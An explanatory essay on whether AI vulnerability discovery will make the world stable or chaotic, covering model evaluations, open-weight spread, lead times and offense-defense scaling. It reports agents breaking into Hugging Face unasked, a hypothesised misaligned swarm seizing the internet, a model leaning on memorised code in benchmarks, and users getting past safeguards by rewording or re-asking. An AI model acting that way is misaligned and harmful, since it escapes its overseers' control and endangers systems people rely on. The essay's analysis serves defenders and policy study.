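# Will the spread of AI vulnerability discovery lead to a stable or a chaotic world?

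## What is AI vulnerability discovery, and what would a stable or a chaotic world look like?

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI systems to find security flaws in software. For decades people did most of this work by hand, and few could do it well. That shortage limited both companies, which could fix only the flaws somebody had found, and attackers, who could use only those they had the skill to find or the money to buy. In 2026 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, became good enough to do much of the work alone. That April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from their employer Anthropic, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

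Repairing a program and breaking into it both require knowing where it is weak. So it is not obvious who gains when nearly everyone can get that knowledge cheaply, and experts have forecast outcomes ranging from almost flawless software to the loss of the internet. Their forecasts use a few technical terms, which are easiest to learn by following a single flaw through its life cycle.

### The life of one flaw

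Suppose a small company makes booking software for medical clinics. One part of the program reads a patient's surname from an online form and copies it into a space that holds sixty letters. The programmer forgot to check that the name fits. That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. It does no harm for eight years because no patient has a surname that long and nobody has looked for the flaw.

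Then somebody goes looking and finds that an overlong name spills into the neighbouring memory. Usually this just crashes the program. With much more work, an attacker may be able to arrange the spill so that the clinic's server runs the attacker's commands. A working method or program that achieves this kind of effect is called an exploit. Many vulnerabilities never yield a useful one. A flaw is a zero-day until the maker offers a fix, even if the maker already knows about the flaw and is working on it.

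A criminal who finds a flaw keeps quiet about it, while a researcher who wants it repaired will normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic gives makers at most 90 days plus a further 45. While they work on a fix, it publishes cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unpublished reports, which are short strings of characters computed from the documents. Nobody can recover a report's text from its fingerprint, but anyone can later check that Anthropic had the report on the day it claimed.

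The company now writes and releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The flaw is then called an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known but still usable against every system whose owner has not installed the patch. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, notice the added length check and infer what was missing. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days.

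Each clinic therefore has its own exposure window, which is the time between when attackers can use the vulnerability and when the clinic's system is fixed. Say that attackers need three days to turn the patch into an exploit. This is realistic, because the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days by May 2025, according to *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A clinic whose computers update overnight has no window. A clinic that updates after thirty days has a window of twenty-seven days. A third clinic has a forgotten copy of the software on an old computer in a back office, and its window stays open until somebody unplugs the computer.

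If a criminal group had instead found the flaw on its own a hundred days before the patch came out, the careful clinic's window would go from nothing to about a hundred days, and the slow clinic's from 27 to 130. AI can change any of these numbers in either direction. It can help the criminals find the flaw earlier, or help the maker find it before the product ships. It can cut the three days to an hour. It can also speed up the writing of the patch, but it does not by itself get anyone at the clinic to install it.

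### How an AI agent searches

An agent is a language model that can run commands, look at the results and decide what to try next. Carlini and colleagues used a simple setup for their searches. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. To save effort, the model first ranked every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines a few constants gets a 1, while a file that handles raw data from the internet, or decides who may log in, gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then each started on a different file, beginning with the highest-ranked, so that they would not all find the same bug.

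Such an agent would read the code behind the clinic's booking form, see that nothing limits the length of the surname, and suspect a flaw. Such suspicions are easy to form and often wrong, since another part of the program may already reject long names. So the agent runs the program and submits an overlong name. If nothing breaks, it may drop the idea, or add diagnostic code and try again. At the end it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that triggers the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. Another copy of the model then reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pursue. Human specialists check the most serious flaws before anyone contacts the program's maker.

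How much one can trust the result depends on the kind of flaw. For memory errors like the clinic's, a standard tool called AddressSanitizer catches the illegal access as it happens, so a reported bug is unlikely to be imaginary. The Anthropic team sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such findings from an earlier model, and all of them were real. Logic errors are harder to confirm. If the clinic's login page also let in anyone who left the password blank, the program would run as written without crashing, and only someone who knows what a login page is for could see the mistake. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does, but they had no near-perfect check on its reports of logic errors.

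The older way to automate the search is fuzzing, which means feeding a program random inputs, without regard to what they mean, until it fails. A fuzzer would throw millions of garbled forms at the booking software and would probably find the overlong name. It would miss the blank password, and it does poorly when a failure requires a very unlikely combination of conditions. FFmpeg, a library many video services rely on, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that had survived sixteen years of fuzzing and human review. The flaw appears only when a single frame of video is cut into vastly more pieces than the handful used in real video.

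Fuzzing also takes more labour than its reputation suggests. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on where the technology is heading, Chauvin points out that a person has to prepare each program for fuzzing, so many important codebases have been fuzzed very little, and that fuzzing mostly doesn't work on network protocols. An AI agent can start by reading the code instead. If the maker sells the program without its source code, a capable model can reconstruct a plausible version of the source and then check suspected vulnerabilities against the original program.

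Discovery ends with a confirmed flaw, and exploit development and intrusion come after it. An attacker can develop an exploit in private, on their own copy of the software, but intrusion means getting into a live network and moving around inside it while its owners may be watching. AI is getting better at all three. Chauvin distinguishes them because he thinks discovery will eventually favour defenders, while exploit development and intrusion mostly favour attackers.

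### Telling a stable world from a chaotic one

In a stable world, attacks continue, but harm stays limited, systems recover, and states do not escalate. In a chaotic world, harm outpaces repair, failures spread between systems, and essential services, trust or restraint between states break down. Both definitions are based on things that people can at least roughly count, not on how many flaws exist.

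| What to measure | Stable | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | Losses level off, or grow no faster than the economy that bears them | Losses grow faster than victims can make repairs |
| Time to recover | Hours or days, without getting longer | Weeks or months, with new attacks arriving before recovery ends |
| Correlated failures | Mostly one organisation or one region at a time | Many organisations at once, through software or suppliers they share |
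| Insurance | Ordinary firms can buy cover | Insurers withdraw, or exclude the largest losses |
| Service availability | People can plan around interruptions to banking, power, water and hospitals | People stop relying on these services |
| Relations between states | Spying and sabotage stay below the level that draws an armed response | A real or suspected cyberattack sets off retaliation that neither side can easily stop |

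The number of successful attacks may well rise in both a stable and a chaotic world, so on its own it is the least informative measure, though it is the one newspapers report most readily. How correlated the failures are matters more. Suppose a country has a thousand hospitals, and each loses its computers on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals are down on a typical day, nearby hospitals take their patients, and thirty are almost never down at once. If all thousand run the same vulnerable program and fail together, the long-run average is still ten a day, but on one day in a hundred no hospital in the country can look up a patient's record.

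Measuring availability is also complicated, because defenders can cause outages themselves. In November 2026 the news outlet Axios gathered the views of more than fifty people from government, business, the AI industry and cybersecurity. According to Inc. Russia's account of the findings, they expected interruptions in 2027 to become as routine as bad weather. Axios added that most of a recent run of outages, which had hit Microsoft, American air traffic and Chase bank, seemed to come from attempts to protect systems rather than from attacks. A customer who cannot reach her money is in the same position either way, so a fair measure has to count both. Bad weather is frequent and costly, but people insure against it and clear up afterwards, so a world in which cyberattacks were like that would belong in the middle column of the table.

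Secure software and political order can also exist without each other, so a forecast of better software is only part of a forecast of stability. Carlini and colleagues describe the last twenty years as a relatively stable equilibrium in which attacks in 2026 still take the same general form as those in 2006, although critical vulnerabilities were abundant throughout. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, has had access to American water, energy and transport networks for more than five years, according to 72news.ru (2026), without this leading to open conflict. Even if software had almost no flaws left, attackers could still steal passwords or deceive employees with faked voices, and a government that blames a neighbour for a blackout might retaliate whether or not the neighbour caused it.

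### Five forecasts

In the most hopeful view, defenders soon gain a lasting advantage. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, 7 April 2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, comes close to this view, though he presents the essay as deliberately optimistic speculation and doesn't say when it might happen. His main reason is that an attacker who finds a flaw can use it only until someone notices, while a defender who finds it can patch the code and deny it to attackers for good. If AI tools search every program before release, new software might ship with no flaws that anyone could easily find. Defenders could also share what they learn, so that a discovery by one protects all. In the most optimistic version, which he calls a self-healing network, AI agents continuously scan the software an organisation runs and repair flaws as they find them.

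Schneier lists five unknowns on which this depends:

- how well AI finds flaws in commercial software when it cannot see the source code;
- how much better AI gets at writing secure code, which in his view it did badly at the time;
- how quickly AI can produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers install them;
- how plentiful and how well hidden the remaining flaws are, and how far attackers work together;
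- whether attackers can manipulate the defenders' own AI systems, for which there may never be a complete cure.

He also makes a large exception for old software and the software in connected cars, cameras and industrial equipment. This software often has no team to maintain it, and some of it cannot be patched.

A second group expects a turbulent period followed by greater security. Carlini and colleagues, writing on the same day as Schneier, warned that the transition "may be tumultuous" but predicted that defence would dominate in the long run. They argue largely from the precedent of fuzzers, which did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but have since become a routine part of defence. They expect language models to follow the same course because defenders will eventually direct more resources at the problem, direct them better, and fix bugs before new code ships.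 Until then, whoever gets the most out of the tools will have the advantage, and they concede that this could be attackers if AI companies release their models carelessly. They do not estimate how long the transition will last.

Chauvin, who wrote some time after Mythos Preview appeared, expects the rough period to fall in 2026 and 2027. He is optimistic about the long run because he thinks defenders can, for the first time, search nearly all of a program instead of sampling it. He expects trouble before then because each patch reveals an old flaw in software that people already use, many of them install the patch late, and many devices rarely or never receive updates. His one large reservation is that intrusions run by AI do not need a steady supply of new flaws. He thinks they could multiply the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people by ten or more and remain a problem long after new flaws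 become scarce.

Schneier had outlined a similar path half a year earlier. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay he wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron for Schneier on Security, describes four possible, overlapping phases. First, AI makes individual researchers more productive and lets many more people do their work, as better tools once did for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). Second, companies make finding flaws a standing operation, which the essay calls VulnOps. Third, discovery and repair become a built-in stage of software production and run continuously before release. Fourth, organisations patch the software they have bought without waiting for its maker, which raises the question of who is liable when such a patch breaks something. The essay describes all of this as speculation and sets no timetable.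 It also includes the opposite fear, that attacks could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to handle them.

The third forecast is a lasting divide between organisations that keep up and organisations that cannot. The NCSC made it in May 2025, eleven months before Mythos Preview. British government assessments attach fixed probability ranges to certain phrases. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" (roughly 5% or less) that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. From this it concluded that there would "almost certainly" (roughly 95% or more) be a digital divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It rated fully automated advanced attacks as unlikely up to 2027, so it expected uneven defence to produce the divide even without them. A bank and its software suppliers could fit the stable column of the table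 while a rural water company fits the chaotic one, and an average would hide the difference.

Retreat is the fourth possibility. If repair cannot keep up, organisations may disconnect what they cannot defend, or let in only people and machines they already know. Examples of this are easier to find than predictions of it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter that in October 2026 the US National Security Agency told the owners of websites built on the PHP programming language to install an urgent fix or go offline until they could, and that many sites, including some run by governments, went offline for a time. Several American banks have started to block AI agents from customers' accounts, even where the customer had given the agent access, which may be a smaller example of retreat. These closures are temporary or narrow, and nobody has shown that they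 will grow into a general withdrawal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he no longer expects to be able to patch all the bugs and that the world will have to "completely switch the defense model", but he did not specify the new model in that remark. A retreat would reduce the number of breaches but make services less available. It would also make patching harder, since machines cut off from the internet cannot download updates from it.

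The last forecast is general breakdown. Its best-known statement comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which also predicts that defence will eventually win. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, calls for slower AI development. In July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having asked them to. Amodei asks what a more capable swarm might do if it were similarly misaligned, meaning similarly ready to pursue ends its makers did not intend. His "worry" is that by some point between March and September 2027 such a swarm could hold the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow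 down* (2026) summarised the warning less conditionally, as AI being capable within six to twelve months of leading a swarm that could take over the entire internet. The warning concerns AI systems that escape their makers' control. The essay separately mentions the danger of criminals with cheap exploits, and either danger could arise without the other.

Security professionals disagreed about the warning within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes one who called a malicious swarm far-fetched, and another, Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thought swarms could already do many billions in damage because they only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify replied that the more useful question is "what 'take over' means operationally". A botnet that sits silently on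 a hundred million machines and one that switches off the payment system would both count as taking over, but only the second would make the world chaotic by the measures above.

Breakdown could also happen without a rogue swarm. The Center for AI Safety reported in late October that some people feared a "hackpocalypse", a period in which everybody knows about a large number of vulnerabilities and nobody can patch them efficiently, so attackers can disrupt almost any service that relies on computers. According to 72news.ru, Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund, disclosed in November 2026 that it was managing its money assuming a one-in-three chance of an attack that undermines the economy within the next year.

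## How widely has the capability spread, and how long does a lead last?

All these forecasts depend partly on who gets the capability first and how long they have it to themselves. Lead time is how long selected defenders have a capability before it becomes widely available. Anthropic tried to create this lead in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that came close to Mythos in some tests and fell well short in others. The lead therefore ended in under five months according to some tests, but continued past the end of August according to others.

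### What Mythos Preview could do

The largest change was in building exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Carlini and colleagues had it try to turn these into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. They also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause in each project, from 1 for a simple crash to 5 for full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got past level 2 only once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten projects, all of them fully patched. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic's testers were most worried by the model's ability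 to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these abilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general progress in programming, reasoning and working unsupervised. If they are right, any company that builds a good enough programming model will get much the same abilities, whether or not it wants them.

Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret and outsiders could check very little. Independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of its expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a small system and retrieving a hidden text. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model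 on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network) that imitates a company with about twenty machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of an expert's time. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second range, built around industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished that range too, also in three of ten attempts.

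These networks were easy targets in important ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was watching for intruders, and it wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

### Was it overstated?

The security practitioners O'Connor and Roccia argued in *Mythos* that people could already find vulnerabilities with earlier tools, and should pay attention to the workflow around a model instead of the model. A source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that earlier models needed detailed instructions, while the Mythos model finds more with a weaker prompt. Even this modest advance could spread the capability further, because many would-be attackers lacked the skill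 to write good instructions.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses finding flaws and exploiting them separately. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend. These estimates support the claim of a jump in exploit capability, although the size of the jump is uncertain.

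The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious published vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million in model use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it. Epoch's best counterexample is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it outperformed the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves the people who read the reports a good deal of time.

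### The restricted models since April

The best restricted models have since gone much further. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger protections and no planted way in. AISI expected no public model to finish it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. On 1 December, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had finished it in all twelve attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven of its attempts that ran to completion. OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never finished it.

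Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations about the result. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was responding, and AISI had switched off one of the standard Windows protections. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers that AISI had meant to isolate, though the models still had no passwords. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

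GPT-6 Astra had more limited success in tests by Irregular, a company that assesses models for security risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was also hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, scoring 52% compared with 51%. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences, and a network that nobody is monitoring is among the easier targets.

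### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, including its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these models with older closed ones. On 70 puzzles, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned its set-up to maximise their performance. It also warned that matching February's models did not mean open developers would soon match April's jump in capability.

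Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provided a first test of this later that month. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, evaluated it jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

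GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai's own figures, reported in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, put it at 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic measured a smaller gap. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic has no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, though a close rival does support its warnings.

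Irregular then tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen scenarios that each required a chain of dependent attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is generous. A stricter measure is the share of individual runs that succeed, and Epoch lists Mythos 5 at only 36.7% by that measure on Irregular's benchmark.

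Open models looked even stronger in two commercial tests in November. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a report in WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder network, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. A Security, an Israeli company, planted flaws in newly created web applications and had seven models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, equalling or beating all five closed models.

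### Why the tests disagree

The tests measure different skills and give the models different amounts of help. A Security gave every model the same 100 leads and ran them all in its own four-agent attack system. This is a good test of whether a model can confirm a suspected flaw, but it does not require the model to search an unfamiliar program from scratch. Each application contained fourteen flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is about one flaw. The comparison included no Anthropic models, and its OpenAI model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI had found far weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

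Z.ai's most striking result has a similar weakness. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark called CyberGym, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Epoch explains that CyberGym gives the model a description of each known flaw and asks for an input that triggers it, so the close scores don't show that the two models are equally good at finding flaws. Epoch also suspects that the best models already score about as high as the benchmark allows, in which case their scores would be close even if one model were better.

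Running an intrusion is harder than solving a short puzzle, partly because many steps have to succeed in a row. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will finish about 19%, and at 90% about 3%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the drop is less steep, but two models that score almost the same on short puzzles can still differ widely in how often they complete an attack on a whole network.

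Models can also score higher by remembering code from their training data. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and found that in roughly 80% of GLM-5.3's successful runs, the model relied partly on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models do this as well. Remembering helps only with code the model was trained on, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model would find flaws in a company's private software.

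The software around the model can matter as much as the model. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, across ten break-in scenarios. But using both models achieved more than using either alone, because they approach problems differently. *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* (Metz) reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. AISI deliberately keeps its set-ups simple so that it can compare models over time. A skilled attacker would build the best system available, as Tenzai did, so simple tests probably understate what experts can do with open models.

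### What a finding or an attack costs

| What the money buys | Closed models | Open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at The Last Ones | About $85 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) | About $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | AISI |
| One puzzle that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) | AISI |
| One attempt at Vals' simulated networks | $17 to $46 (GPT-6 Sol) | $2 to $3 (DeepSeek) | Mediafax |
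| One confirmed flaw in A Security's test | $9.54 to $31.85 | $0.81 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), $10.49 (GLM-5.3) | Infosecurity Magazine |

Open models are usually cheaper, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but a cheap attempt may achieve nothing. DeepSeek V4-Pro's attack cost $1.19 and stalled earlier than those of a mid-range closed model seven months older. A Security's figures also leave out the cost of finding the leads. The Anthropic search that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD gives a more complete figure. Its thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, or some hundreds of dollars per finding, not counting human checks. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

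An attacker could make at least fifteen attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one expensive attempt with GPT-6 Sol. The extra attempts help a great deal in searching for flaws, where failures cost only money, but less in an intrusion, where every failure may alert the defenders. They don't help when the model lacks the skill, as Kimi K3 seemed to with the hardest exploits. Closed models are getting cheaper too. The median successful attack on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

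### How a capability gets out

Open release is the simplest way for the capability to spread, and nobody can reverse it. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3, then published it under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but AISI points out that it permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The remaining safeguards are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits.

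A developer can also train a new model on a better model's answers, which researchers call distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. A distilled model can learn only from the answers its developer can collect. If the American companies don't give ordinary customers access to their models' best exploit-writing, a rival can collect plenty of good code from those models but few finished exploits. This would fit Kimi K3's results, but it is a conjecture about how Moonshot trained the model.

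Restricting access would slow copying, but it can't stop another company from developing the skill on its own. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 24% on ExploitBench in tests that CAISI and AISI published in July. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Different testers produced the two scores, but the increase is too large to dismiss easily. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the whole improvement to further training.

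Theft would be faster than either. A model's weights are files, and a thief who copied them would have the full capability at once, without the safeguards the company runs on its own servers. The owner would still have the model and might not notice the theft. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so comparisons of published models cannot show whether this has happened.

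Finally, an attacker can misuse a commercial model without having a copy of it, by disguising an attack as defensive work or finding a wording that gets past the safeguards. The attacker doesn't have to wait for an open copy, but the company may notice and close the account. The safeguards also complicate the comparisons above, because AISI and CAISI tested the American models without them to measure the models' full capabilities. A criminal with an ordinary account gets a more restricted version, so a slightly weaker open model that never refuses may be more useful to them.

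### Estimates of the lead

Most direct estimates of the lead are close together. AISI estimated four to seven months in July. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had said five to seven in June. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Irregular's results suggest a somewhat longer gap, because GLM-5.3's progress in August resembled what Irregular had first seen in a closed model from the previous December. Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for the lead in overall ability, though the lead may already be close to zero for confirming flaws with good software around the model, and may exceed eight months for building the hardest exploits.

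A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In February AISI estimated that the length of tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means the closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so the real difference may be larger.

The range is also based on a few models from three Chinese companies. If one of those companies kept its next model closed, the lead could grow by months without any change in what researchers know how to build, and a theft could end it overnight. Past gaps may be a poor guide after a sudden jump like the one in April or Zero Energy. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the Zero Energy level during 2027, according to Diario TI. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* attributes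 the estimate to AISI and says only that open-weight models may reach that level by then. Even Haigh's firmer forecast allows a lead of two months to more than a year, counting from AISI's tests in November.

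## Does finding more vulnerabilities leave attackers with fewer?

A few months' lead helps defenders most if they can use it to remove flaws that never come back. The main argument for long-run stability also depends on flaws staying fixed. Attackers who rely on zero-days can use only flaws that they have found and defenders have not fixed. If defenders eventually find and fix nearly every flaw, attackers will run short of zero-days however good their tools are. They could still use n-days against anyone who installs patches late, so the argument covers only part of the danger.

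### A worked example

Suppose a program contains N flaws that an attacker could use. Each side's coverage is the share of these flaws it has found, written a for attackers and d for defenders. Assume for now that defenders fix everything they find. If the two sides search independently, defenders have missed a fraction 1 − d of the flaws attackers found, the same fraction they missed of all the flaws. Attackers therefore have Na(1 − d) usable flaws.

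Now let N be 1,000 and give both sides the same tools, so that their coverage is always equal.

| Coverage on each side | Flaws attackers have found | Of these, fixed by defenders | Left for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 98% | 980 | 960.4 | 19.6 |

The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real program. Between the first row and the second, defenders improve as much as attackers do, yet the attackers' stock grows almost thirteenfold. When coverage, the share of flaws each side has found, is low, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so the attackers' stock nearly doubles when both double their efforts. The stock peaks when each side has found half the flaws, then shrinks, but it doesn't return to its starting size until coverage reaches 98%. Even that may not help much, because attackers often need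 only one good flaw. Coverage would have to reach about 99.9% before they could expect to have fewer than one.

The last row is better for defenders than the first because each zero-day takes more work to find. At 2% coverage, defenders have missed almost every flaw an attacker finds, while at 98% an attacker has to find about fifty flaws to get one that defenders missed. But AI also reduces the work of finding each flaw, and if it did so fiftyfold, a zero-day would take an attacker about as much work as before.

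The peak is lower if defenders start earlier. Suppose they have searched the program twice by the time attackers have searched it once, and every search has the same chance of finding any given flaw. When attackers have missed half the flaws, defenders have missed only a quarter, which leaves attackers with 125 usable flaws instead of 250. The peak is now about 148, and once attackers have found 90% of the flaws, they can use only 9 instead of 90.

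Defenders also benefit if both sides tend to find the same flaws. On a scale where 0 means independent search and 1 means both sides always find the same flaws, a correlation of 0.5 halves every number in the last column. Attackers can reduce this overlap by searching where they think nobody has looked. In the worst case, if each side finds 50% of the flaws, attackers find exactly the 500 that defenders missed.

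The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the maker fixes the flaws defenders find. If both sides find 98% of the flaws but the maker fixes only half of those that defenders report, attackers have about 500 usable flaws.

### Why effort helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) derived this pattern in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, well before language models could find flaws. They measured each side's effort by the number of flaws it could expect to discover, and found that when both sides invest more, the increase favours offence at first and defence later. They found the same pattern in a simple model of land invasions. A country that builds a wall along half its border gains little, because the invader goes around it, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. In software, the flaws that only the attacker has found correspond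 to the gaps in the wall.

Some kinds of conflict never reach the second stage. In another of their cases, a warship fires missiles at incoming missiles, and some of its shots miss. If both sides fire twice as many, about twice as many get through. Each further doubling has the same effect because the ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors. The hopeful forecast for software therefore holds only if the number of flaws is limited and defenders can find nearly all of them.

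Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search, that the sides search independently, and that the number of flaws each finds grows in step with its effort. They report that the basic pattern stays the same if the searches are not independent or if each extra hour of work yields less. When they applied the model to automated tools, they called the short-term effect ambiguous. More searching would help attackers at first, but tools might also lead the two sides to find more of the same flaws, which favours defenders. In the long run, they expected defenders to win clearly only if they could find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers added new ones.

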